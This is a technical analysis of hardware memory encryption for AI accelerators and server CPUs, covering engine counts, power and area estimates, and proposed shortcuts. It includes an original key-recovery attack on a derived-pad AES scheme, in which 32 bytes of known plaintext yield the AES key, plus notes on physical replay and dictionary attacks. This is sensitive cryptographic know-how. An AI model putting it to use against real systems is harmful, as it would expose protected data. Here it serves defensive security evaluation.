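Intel designed its first memory encryption engine for SGX, which protects selected programs from the rest of the machine. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the version in Intel's Skylake processors. It uses AES counter mode with a 128-bit key. Every 64-byte line of protected memory has its own 56-bit counter and 56-bit authentication tag. An integrity tree with its root on the chip prevents an attacker from restoring old data.

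The engine's AES unit accepts one 16-byte block per cycle at up to 3.2 GHz, which gives 51 GB/s. Gueron uses that clock, an upper limit for an overclocked chip, to work out how fast an attack could go, so the normal clock may be lower. Each pseudo-channel on the reference GPU needs only 31 GB/s, which a similar unit would provide at 1.95 GHz. A 4 nm-class GPU should have little trouble reaching that clock, since Intel sold this unit in ordinary 14 nm processors.

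Gueron gives no area or power figures for the engine. Die area was so scarce that Intel used a compact S-box calculation, based on the same kind of arithmetic as its 45 nm accelerator.

Writing one protected line takes five runs of AES, four for the pads and one for the tag. It also takes ten multiplications for the tag and at least two transfers to memory, one for the data and one for the line that holds its tag. Gueron's figures give the maximum rate for each part of the system:

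| Part | Capacity per second | Used per write | Writes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES unit | 3.2 billion blocks | 5 | 640 million |
| Multiplier | 3.2 billion multiplications | 10 | 320 million |
| Memory controller | 537 million lines | 2 | 268 million |

The memory controller is the slowest part, so the AES unit is busy at most 42% of the time during writes.

Fetching counters increases the imbalance. If no counters are on the chip, a read must fetch six lines: the data, its tag, its counter and three levels of the tree. Decrypting and checking them takes nine runs of AES, four for pads and five for tags, while six lines of ordinary data would take 24. Metadata therefore uses up the memory bandwidth long before it uses up the AES unit's capacity, as Yuan and colleagues found in their simulated Volta GPU.

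Gueron measured the slowdown on an engineering sample of the processor by running a Go-playing program on ten input files, inside and outside SGX. The program ran 5.5% slower on average inside SGX, and between 2.2% and 14% slower depending on the input. Most of the slowdown should come from memory encryption, because the program fit entirely in protected memory and did little else that SGX would slow down. The test measured authenticated counter mode for one program and a protected region of 128 MB, of which only 96 MB holds data. The result can't be used to predict the slowdown for a GPU that protects 180 GB.

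### Direct encryption in newer CPUs

Most server CPUs now encrypt their memory without storing counters. Wang, Kotra and colleagues give as examples Intel's TME and the later version of SGX, and AMD's SME and SEV, all of which use AES-XTS. Dropping the counters made it practical to encrypt the whole memory.

Intel (2026) describes three versions of its current scheme. The first, Total Memory Encryption (TME), encrypts all external memory with a single 128-bit or 256-bit key. The second lets each page of memory use a different key, so that every virtual machine can have its own. The third adds an authentication tag to each 64-byte line; Intel gives both 28 and 29 bits as the tag's length.

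The tags need no extra AES runs because Intel computes them with SHA-3, a hash function. They also take up no extra memory capacity or bandwidth because they replace some of the error-correction bits that travel with each line, but this weakens error correction. Intel doesn't give the area of the SHA-3 hardware.

A 28-bit tag is half as long as SGX's. A shorter tag is tolerable partly because tampering is harder to exploit with AES-XTS, where changing one bit of the ciphertext scrambles the whole 16-byte block of plaintext, not just the matching bit. But it is still much easier to guess. Gueron assumes that an attacker on SGX could reset the machine and try another forgery a thousand times a second. At that rate, guessing a 28-bit tag would take three days on average, compared with about 2 million years for a 56-bit tag.

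Intel's table of security properties lists its scheme's confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial". It lists no protection, with or without tags, against an attacker who physically restores old data. AES-XTS ciphertext repeats whenever the same value returns to the same address, so an attacker who watches a location for long enough can build a dictionary of its values.

Model weights are less exposed to this than most data because they don't change while the model runs. An attacker who records their ciphertext repeatedly learns nothing new after the first recording. The KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, changes constantly, so it is more exposed.

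AMD also puts AES-XTS engines in the memory controllers of its EPYC 9005 server CPUs, according to its architecture paper for them. The engines support 128-bit and 256-bit keys. The controllers are on a separate 6 nm I/O die, while the cores are on 3 nm or 4 nm dies. Encrypting all of the memory is off by default and "slightly increases memory latency", according to AMD's tuning guide for the same processors. The guide doesn't give the increase in nanoseconds, so the best available figure is the 10 ns that Wang, Kotra and colleagues measured on an Intel CPU, where programs with irregular memory access ran 9% slower.

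These products are therefore a guide to the overhead of direct encryption with a short tag or none, which is much lower than that of authenticated counter mode. They also defend against a weaker attacker than the draft SL5 standard covers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to researchers who found that someone with administrator rights and physical access to the motherboard could potentially compromise encrypted virtual machines. AMD planned no fix, because the attack was outside its published threat model. For EPYC 9006, its newest generation, AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the new security features.

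### Engines for twelve memory channels

An EPYC 9005 has twelve channels of DDR5-6400 memory, with a total bandwidth of 614 GB/s. A pipelined AES engine running at 2 GHz processes 32 GB/s, so matching that bandwidth takes at least 20 engines. Each channel carries 51.2 GB/s and needs two engines of its own, which brings the total to 24. AMD doesn't publish the actual number of engines.

A designer could build the reference GPU's encryption from a server CPU's memory engine by speeding it up by about a fifth and using eleven times as many, even though the GPU has 13 times the bandwidth. Each half of a DDR5 channel has 32 data wires, the same number as an HBM pseudo-channel. At 6.4 Gb/s per wire, one engine per half-channel has to run at 1.6 GHz. The reference GPU's wires are 22% faster, so its engines have to run at 1.95 GHz, and it has 256 groups of 32 wires compared with the CPU's 24.

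These counts leave out some of the work in AES-XTS. Computing the address-dependent value $T$ also takes a run of AES, so each 64-byte line needs one run for $T$ and four for its data, which raises the total by a quarter. Each channel on the EPYC 9005 then needs 64 GB/s of AES throughput, the most that two engines at 2 GHz can provide.

For the reference GPU, the same extra work would raise the minimum for direct encryption from 250 engines to 313. The increase is avoidable for long sequential reads because AES-XTS can derive the values for neighbouring blocks from a single AES result with a simple multiplication. If the controller kept that result, one AES run could serve a whole 4 KB page.

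If AMD uses separate hardware for encryption and decryption, the real number of engines could be closer to twice the estimate.

### Which costs grow with bandwidth

The number of engines grows in proportion to bandwidth, and so do their total area and power. Scaling down the reference GPU's central estimates by a factor of 13 gives about 0.3 mm² and 2.8 W for a CPU with 614 GB/s. Both figures would be somewhat higher in AMD's 6 nm process and somewhat lower without the tags that the central estimates include. An EPYC 9005 can draw up to 500 W, so the engines would take about 0.6% of its power, compared with 3.7% for the reference GPU. The GPU's share is larger because the GPU has 6.5 times as much memory bandwidth per watt.

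The latency of a single read doesn't grow with bandwidth, so the 10 ns measured on an Intel CPU is useful evidence for a GPU. GPUs tolerate latency much better than CPUs do, so the 9% slowdown isn't useful evidence for them.

The amount of hardware needed to store keys depends mainly on how many there are. AMD's EPYC 9005 supports up to 1,006 keys because a cloud server may run hundreds of virtual machines. Storing all the round keys for that many 256-bit AES-XTS keys would take about 480 KB. Storing only the main keys would take 64 KB, but the engine would then have to generate round keys while running. A GPU needs only one memory key if it serves one customer at a time, or a handful if several customers share it, so it can avoid most of this hardware.

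SGX's metadata grows with memory capacity. The engine reserves a quarter of the protected region for it, which would be 45 GB on a GPU with 180 GB. The part of the tree stored on the chip would grow from 4 KB to about 5.5 MB. Adding a level to the tree would divide the on-chip part by eight, but a read that found none of its counters on the chip would have to fetch another line.

Faster memory also uses up a key sooner. In counter mode, ciphertext becomes very slightly distinguishable from random data as more blocks are encrypted with the same key. Gueron puts an attacker's advantage at no more than about 1 in 8,000 after $2^{56}$ written lines, which SGX would take over eight years to write. A GPU writing 8 TB/s without tags would write that many lines in under a week. A longer key doesn't help, because the limit comes from AES's 128-bit block size.

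Only writes count towards this limit, since rereading weights produces no new ciphertext. If 5% of the traffic were writes, the GPU would take more than four months to reach it. Changing the memory key at every restart would probably be enough for an inference GPU, but a GPU used for training writes much more and might need a new key every few weeks.

### The RTX PRO 6000

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is from the same generation as the B200 but uses GDDR7, memory chips that sit on the circuit board around the GPU. In its August release notes for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) says that in this mode "transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted." The B200's entry is almost the same but omits that sentence.

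The difference fits NVIDIA's threat model, because an attacker can probe the wires to GDDR7 chips without opening the GPU package. NVIDIA doesn't give this as the reason, but it apparently considered memory encryption worth the die area, power and latency when the wires were exposed.

The datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s over 512 data wires. Encrypting all of that traffic would take 50 pipelined engines at 2 GHz, a fifth of the minimum number for the reference GPU. GDDR7 divides each chip's 32 wires into four channels, so the card has 64 channels of 25 GB/s each. With one engine per channel, each engine would have to run at only 1.56 GHz.

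Server CPUs are about to reach 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* gives that figure for a single EPYC 9006 processor, also known as Venice. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) says the processor has up to 16 memory channels and supports memory modules running at 12,800 million transfers per second. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, AMD was aiming to launch the 256-core model in the last quarter of 2026. Encrypting all of the processor's memory traffic would take 52 AES engines at 2 GHz, or 64 if each channel had its own set.

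| Processor | Memory bandwidth | Minimum engines at 2 GHz | Separate engines for each channel | Estimated power | Share of power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 | 614 GB/s | 20 | 24 | 2.8 W | 0.6% of 500 W |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 1,597 GB/s | 50 | 64 | 7.3 W | 1.2% of 600 W |
| EPYC 9006 | 1,638 GB/s | 52 | 64 | 7.5 W | – |
| Reference GPU | 8,000 GB/s | 250 | 256 | 37 W | 3.7% of 1,000 W |

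The engine counts in the table cover only data, not tags or the extra AES-XTS runs. The power column applies the central estimate of 0.57 pJ per bit to all four chips, although their manufacturing processes and tags differ. None of the engine or power figures comes from the manufacturers.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the cipher mode, key length, area or power of the RTX PRO 6000's memory encryption. The release notes don't mention authentication tags, and "encrypted" implies only confidentiality. Direct encryption without tags seems the most likely design, because it needs no stored counters and Intel and AMD use it, but this is a guess.

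NVIDIA has already designed, tested and sold a Blackwell GPU that encrypts its memory at 1.6 TB/s, so adding memory encryption to the B200 would extend existing work. The B200 would need about five times as much AES throughput in a different kind of memory controller, and its chip has less spare room at the edges.

### Why the server card has slower memory

The workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000 has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, 12% more than the server version. NVIDIA lists the same 96 GB of GDDR7 for both. There is no evidence that encryption causes the difference in bandwidth.

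Each card's published bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each wire, which is 25 Gb/s on the server card and 28 Gb/s on the workstation card. Encryption doesn't lower the wire speed, and any bandwidth used by counters or tags would reduce the data rate that programs achieve, not the published figure. NVIDIA could have chosen the slower memory clock because the server card's encryption engines couldn't keep up, but lower power, easier cooling and fewer memory errors are at least as plausible reasons in a server.

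### Performance with confidential mode on

NVIDIA's most detailed performance figures for confidential computing are for a different GPU, the B300. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests with a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The tests varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and used two prompt lengths, with 1,024 tokens of output each time.

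| Prompt length | Loss of throughput with confidential mode on |
|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% |

NVIDIA attributes the overhead to the extra time the CPU takes to send each piece of work to the GPU securely, and to the lower bandwidth of encrypted transfers between them. The extra time is often more important for inference. It affects small pieces of work most, which would explain why the losses were generally smaller with long prompts.

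The B300's HBM is presumably unencrypted, like the B200's, so these losses probably come from parts of confidential mode other than memory encryption. The RTX PRO 6000 should have similar overheads because it also exchanges encrypted data with the CPU through a staging area in the CPU's memory. Testing a whole language model on that card would measure these overheads together with the slowdown from encrypting GDDR7, and even a 5% total slowdown could come entirely from the connection to the CPU.

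Separating them would require a test that doesn't involve the CPU. A researcher could load data onto the card, run a pointer chase and a long sequential read entirely on the GPU, and compare the results with confidential mode on and off. NVIDIA's usual timing functions don't work in this mode, according to the release notes, but a program can read the GPU's own timer.

The results might also reveal the cipher mode:

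- Direct encryption would add roughly 7 to 15 ns to each read in the pointer chase and leave the speed of sequential reads unchanged.
- Counter mode with counters in memory would add little latency when the counters were already on the chip and much more when they weren't. It would also reduce the bandwidth or usable capacity, unless the counters were stored in spare error-correction bits.
- Too few engines would limit the speed of sequential reads. With 32 engines at 2 GHz, for example, it would fall to about 1,000 GB/s.

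Data might pass through the engines' pipeline even when encryption is off. Latency would then be the same in both modes, but both would include the delay the pipeline adds.

The result would help decide how many engines an encrypted B200 needs. If sequential reads on the RTX PRO 6000 stayed at full speed, NVIDIA would already have built enough AES hardware for 1.6 TB/s. Measuring the card's power with the mode on and off would be even more useful, because power is the least certain of the estimates for 8 TB/s. An increase of about 7 W would match the central estimate, but the power of a 600 W card normally varies by close to that much, so detecting the increase would take careful averaging.

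### Processors with HBM

A shipped processor that encrypts HBM would be a better comparison than any of these. Two candidates are Intel's Xeon Max, a server CPU with four stacks of HBM in its package, and AMD's MI300A, which combines CPU cores and a GPU.

Intel's general description of TME doesn't make clear whether TME encrypts the Xeon Max's HBM. Intel says that TME covers a system's entire physical memory and encrypts all data on external memory buses, but a connection inside the package may not count as an external bus. Intel also warns that not all of its chips support memory protection for every type of memory.

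The MI300A would be a strong precedent if it encrypts its HBM, which provides 5.3 TB/s, two thirds of the reference GPU's bandwidth. Encrypting that traffic would take 166 engines at 2 GHz. AMD's documents for EPYC describe encryption of data on DIMMs, the plug-in memory modules used in servers, but the MI300A has no DIMMs, so its HBM may not have the same protection. Memory encryption hasn't been confirmed for either chip, so the RTX PRO 6000 remains the closest known case.

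## Ways to use fewer or cheaper engines

In the central estimates, the AES pipelines, without tags or pad buffers, take up about 2.4 mm² and draw 27 W, so no shortcut in the encryption itself can save more than that. Researchers have proposed deriving several pads from one run of AES, replacing AES with a lighter cipher, running AES inside on-chip memory and running it in software on the GPU's cores. Deriving several pads from one run would save about three quarters of the area and power, but an attacker who knew 32 bytes of plaintext could recover a 128-bit key.

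### Several pads from one AES run

AES processes 16 bytes per run, but chips move data in larger chunks. Encrypting all four 16-byte blocks of a 64-byte chunk with the same pad would need only a quarter of the AES runs, but *SeDA* describes an attack on this scheme. Neural-network data contains many zeros, so the most common ciphertext block in a chunk probably stands for zeros. XORing the pad with zeros leaves it unchanged, so this block would be the pad itself, and an attacker could use it to decrypt the rest of the chunk.

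The proposed remedy gives each block its own pad without running AES again. The engine encrypts the address and counter of the whole chunk to make a shared pad. It then XORs a different round key into the shared pad for each block:

$$\text{pad}_i = S \oplus K_i, \qquad S = \mathrm{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{counter})$$

Here $S$ is the shared pad and $K_i$ is one of the round keys that AES derives from the main key $K$. A 128-bit key produces 11 round keys, enough for 176 bytes of data. In the 2026 extension, Xuan and colleagues XOR several round keys together instead of using them one at a time. They count 1,024 combinations for a 128-bit key and 16,384 for a 256-bit key.

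The only extra hardware is a set of XOR gates. In both papers' 28 nm simulations, area and power stayed almost flat as bandwidth increased, whereas adding engines made them grow in proportion. On the reference GPU, one AES run per 64 bytes would reduce the minimum number of engines at 2 GHz from 250 to 63, saving about 1.8 mm² and 20 W.

### Recovering the key from derived pads

Xuan and colleagues argue that XORing a pseudorandom value with a fixed, unknown value gives another pseudorandom value. This is correct for each pad on its own, but an attacker can look at two pads together. Let $D_i$ and $D_j$ be two plaintext blocks in the same chunk, and $C_i$ and $C_j$ their ciphertexts. Then

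$$C_i \oplus C_j = D_i \oplus D_j \oplus K_i \oplus K_j$$

The shared pad cancels out, and so does everything that depended on the address and counter. The remaining term, $K_i \oplus K_j$, is the same in every chunk encrypted with the same key. An attacker who knows both plaintext blocks in one chunk can calculate this term and use it to get $D_i \oplus D_j$ for every other chunk in memory. The original attack on zeros also works again, because the attacker can remove the differences between the pads.

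Nobody appears to have published a critique of the scheme, so this analysis is original and has had no outside review. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, and it shows a weakness that goes beyond leaking XORs of plaintext.

AES derives its round keys in four-byte words. With a 128-bit key, words $w_0$ to $w_3$ are the main key and the first round key, $w_4$ to $w_7$ are the second round key, and so on. Each new word is

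$$w_n = w_{n-4} \oplus w_{n-1}$$

except that when $n$ is a multiple of 4, $w_{n-1}$ first goes through a function $g$. This function rotates the bytes, replaces them using the S-box and XORs in a public constant. Anyone can reverse it.

Suppose the attacker has the XOR of the first two round keys. Word by word, it contains:

| Words XORed together | Result |
|---|---|
| $w_0 \oplus w_4$ | $g(w_3)$ |
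| $w_1 \oplus w_5$ | $w_4$ |
| $w_2 \oplus w_6$ | $w_5$ |
| $w_3 \oplus w_7$ | $w_6$ |

Reversing $g$ gives $w_3$, so the attacker now has $w_3$ to $w_6$. The other three words of the main key are $w_2 = w_5 \oplus w_6$, $w_1 = w_4 \oplus w_5$ and $w_0 = w_4 \oplus g(w_3)$. An attacker who knows the plaintext of two neighbouring blocks, 32 bytes in total, can therefore recover the main key in a few dozen operations and decrypt the whole memory.

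Recovering a 256-bit key takes slightly more known plaintext, because each word depends on the one eight places earlier and the attacker needs eight consecutive words instead of four. XORing the first and third round keys gives $w_7$ to $w_{10}$, and XORing the second and fourth gives $w_{11}$ to $w_{14}$. If round keys are assigned in order, as in *SeDA*, 64 bytes of known plaintext are enough.

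Known plaintext is easy to get. Freshly wiped memory probably holds zeros, and a customer who sends a prompt knows what it says. An attacker might not need known plaintext, though. If two bytes come independently from the same uneven distribution, their XOR is zero more often than any other value. The most common value of each byte of $C_i \oplus C_j$ across memory is then the matching byte of $K_i \oplus K_j$. A GPU with 180 GB of memory has 2.8 billion 64-byte chunks, so even a slight unevenness in the weights could be detectable.

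Xuan and colleagues consider one kind of attack, in which someone manipulates related keys. They dismiss it because the main key stays secret, the round keys only make pads, and each pad includes the chunk's own address and counter. The address and counter don't help because they cancel out. Using round keys to make pads is the weakness, because only one XOR then separates the round keys from the ciphertext.

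The random combinations of round keys make it harder to recover the key, but no harder to recover the XORs of plaintexts. The chip has to use the same combination when it reads a block as when it wrote it, so the choice must be fixed or calculable. If it is fixed, the difference between two pads recurs in every chunk. If it varies, XORing two combinations gives another of the 1,024 combinations, so each difference recurs millions of times in a full memory. An attacker who collected enough independent differences, and knew which combinations they came from, could XOR them together to get the difference between neighbouring round keys and proceed as above.

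For chunks that need more pads, *SeDA* suggests deriving a new set of round keys from $K \oplus (\text{address} \,\|\, \text{counter})$. The differences between pads then no longer repeat across memory. But an attacker who knows 32 bytes of one chunk's plaintext can recover that chunk's derived key, XOR out the address and counter, which aren't secret, and obtain $K$.

Replacing the round keys with independent secret constants would protect the main key, but the differences would still recur and expose the data. I can't see a low-overhead fix within counter mode, where only the pad protects the data.

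Both papers also combine the authentication tags of all the blocks in a neural-network layer into a single tag, which can stay on the chip. This technique doesn't depend on derived pads. In simulation it added at most 0.12% to memory traffic, compared with about 12.5% for one tag per 64 bytes. Most of the papers' reported 12% performance gain comes from this technique. However, the chip can't confirm the data is genuine until it has read the whole layer.

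### Lighter ciphers

PRINCE (2012) and QARMA (2017) are block ciphers designed for low latency in hardware. PRINCE encrypts 8-byte blocks with a 128-bit key in 12 rounds, each simpler than an AES round. QARMA comes in 8-byte and 16-byte versions and takes an extra input, such as a memory address, so that the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. NXP uses PRINCE to encrypt flash memory in some microcontrollers, and Arm processors can use QARMA to sign pointers.

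A smaller circuit would be more useful here than lower latency. Counter mode already hides nearly all of the AES delay, and even direct encryption adds only 2% to 5% to read latency.

The PRINCE paper puts the complete cipher at about 8,000 gates, without pipeline registers. Registers to store 64 bits after each of the 12 rounds would add roughly 4,000 gates. Two such pipelines would take about 25,000 gates and match an AES engine's 16 bytes per cycle. That is about a third of the 78,800 gates in the smallest pipelined AES engine. This comparison is rough because either cipher could need larger gates or more stages to reach 2 GHz.

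The 8-byte block is a serious problem for a large memory. In counter mode, the ciphertext becomes easy to distinguish from random data after about $2^{32}$ blocks under one key. Filling 180 GB once takes 22.5 billion blocks, about five times that number. The label that the cipher encrypts is also only 64 bits long. Numbering the blocks takes 35 of those bits, which leaves 29 for the counter.

QARMA's 16-byte version avoids both problems, but it has more rounds and processes twice as much data in each, so it would save less. Neither cipher is a NIST standard, and both have had much less public analysis than AES. An organisation worried about state laboratories would probably not accept these drawbacks to save a couple of square millimetres.

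### AES inside on-chip memory

*Sealer* (Zhang, Naghibijouybari and Sadredini, 2022) proposes running AES inside the SRAM arrays of a processor's cache. Switching on two rows of an array at once lets the circuits at its edge read the AND and NOR of the two rows, from which they can form the XOR. The S-box is a table stored in the same array, and each data byte is the address of the row that holds its replacement.

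One array has 256 rows and 256 columns, divided into six strips. Each strip holds a copy of the S-box, the round keys, some working space and up to 51 blocks of data. The array can encrypt six blocks at a time, one per strip. The changes to ordinary SRAM add less than 1.55% to its area.

The design is reported to have up to 91 times the throughput per unit of area of an earlier one that runs AES inside MRAM, a magnetic type of memory that is far slower. The advantage is 7.2 times when the earlier design is rebuilt in SRAM. Zhang and colleagues don't compare throughput per area with a dedicated AES engine.

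The published latency comparison with Intel's 45 nm accelerator allows a rough estimate of the SRAM design's throughput. The SRAM design encrypts 192 blocks, or 3,072 bytes, 9.8 times faster than one Intel accelerator. At 53 Gb/s the accelerator takes 464 ns, so the SRAM design takes about 47 ns and processes about 65 GB/s, as much as ten Intel accelerators.

The 192 blocks take 32 arrays of 8 KB, or 256 KB. The paper gives 2 MB, which should probably be 2 megabits. Reaching 8 TB/s would take 123 times as much memory, about 32 MB. In N5, the memory cells alone would cover 5.4 mm², more than twice the central estimate for dedicated AES pipelines. If 2 MB is correct, the cells would cover 43 mm². The timings are for a 28 nm process, so a newer process would need fewer arrays, but a 256-bit key would need more.

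The 1.55% therefore leaves out most of the overhead, which is the cache space that can't hold other data during encryption. Moving counters into the arrays and pads out of them would also take time and energy. The design makes more sense for a processor that encrypts in short bursts and can use the SRAM as cache in between. A GPU generating text would need the arrays for encryption almost constantly.

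### AES on the GPU's own cores

Software encryption needs no new circuits. A GPU program would read ciphertext from HBM, decrypt it in the core's registers, and encrypt any results before writing them back. Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention this option in *Part II* of their report on hardware-enabled guarantees and note that getting the keys safely to the GPU is an unsolved problem.

The H100's matrix-multiplication units can't do the table lookups and XORs that AES needs, so its ordinary cores have to do them, much more slowly. At 8 TB/s, the estimate of 75 operations per byte comes to 30% of the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, but only the matrix units can reach that rate, so the 30% figure understates the load on the ordinary cores.

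*Optimization of Advanced Encryption Standard on Graphics Processing Units* (Tezcan, 2021) describes a faster way to run AES in software on a GPU. It combines most of each round into a lookup table, so a round takes 16 lookups and 16 XORs. The table sits in fast memory shared by the threads of a core. That memory has 32 banks, and threads that need the same bank have to wait for each other. Tezcan gave each of 32 threads its own copy of the table, which removed the waiting and made AES at least 2.56 times faster than the best earlier GPU versions.

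Tezcan's later slides, *GPU Optimization of Advanced Encryption Standard*, add results for newer cards. In *First Fully Pipelined High Throughput FPGA Implementation and GPU Optimization*, Malal and Tezcan (2026) tested a variant of AES with wider, 32-byte blocks and describe its speed as comparable to the best AES-256 results.

| GPU | Cipher | Throughput | GPUs needed for 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
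| RTX 2070 Super | AES-128 | 879 Gb/s | 73 |
| RTX 2070 Super | AES-256 | 607 Gb/s | 106 |
| RTX 3080 | AES-128 | 1,623 Gb/s | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | AES-128 | 4,215 Gb/s | 16 |
| RTX 4090 | AES with 32-byte blocks | 3,054 Gb/s | 21 |

The RTX 4090 has 128 streaming multiprocessors and the B200 has 148. If each multiprocessor on the B200 ran AES-128 as fast as one on the RTX 4090, the whole GPU could encrypt about 0.6 TB/s, or 8% of its memory bandwidth, with no time left for other work. Reading 70 GB of weights for each token would take at least 115 ms instead of 9 ms.

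The power figures are worse. The RTX 2070 Super encrypts 4.1 Gb/s per watt of its rated power, so encrypting 8 TB/s at that efficiency would take nearly 16 kW. That is about 245 pJ per bit, almost 600 times the central estimate for dedicated pipelines. Newer GPUs are more efficient, but nowhere near 600 times more.

A lighter cipher helps in software as well. Tezcan quotes speeds on an RTX 2070 of 2,593 Gb/s for LEA and 3,063 Gb/s for CHAM, two ciphers built from additions, rotations and XORs. Even at the higher speed, encrypting 8 TB/s would take 21 of those cards.

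Calculating AES-GCM tags adds more work, and it suits a GPU badly because it is a long chain of steps that each need the previous result. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (Lemes-Perera, Alarcon et al., 2026) rearranges the chain into a tree so that many threads can share it. The software encrypts astronomical images and only has to keep up with storage, which is far slower than HBM.

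Software encryption also protects less data than encryption hardware in the memory controller. When a program runs out of registers, the GPU moves some of their contents to memory, where they would be written as plaintext unless the programmer prevented it. Every program on the GPU would have to handle this correctly. Software encryption could still be useful for data that the GPU rarely accesses, such as the weights of a model that is idle between requests.

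### What there is to save

Saving 20 W would raise the core clock of a GPU at its power limit by about 1%, under the same assumptions as before, and cut the electricity bill by roughly $18 a year. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically tolerate added costs of 1% to 2% for security hardware, and 5% if regulations required it. At the central estimate, full AES uses 3.7% of the GPU's power and 0.25% of its silicon, which is already roughly within that range. Using a weaker cipher to reduce this overhead slightly would be a poor trade when the purpose is to keep out a state laboratory.

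A designer who needs to save power has safer choices. Using a 128-bit key saves about 8 W and 0.7 mm². Leaving out authentication tags saves slightly more but removes protection against tampering.

Shortcuts are easier to justify on smaller chips, though sometimes only slightly. In the TPU-like accelerator that Xuan and colleagues simulated, replacing the 14 round-parallel engines with one engine and some XOR gates would save up to 120,000 gates. That is about 0.05 mm² at 28 nm, or 0.015% of the real TPU's 331 mm². The savings matter much more on a chip as small as Eyeriss. A lighter cipher with a 16-byte block might be reasonable there, particularly if the chip runs on a battery and its owner doesn't expect an attack by a government.
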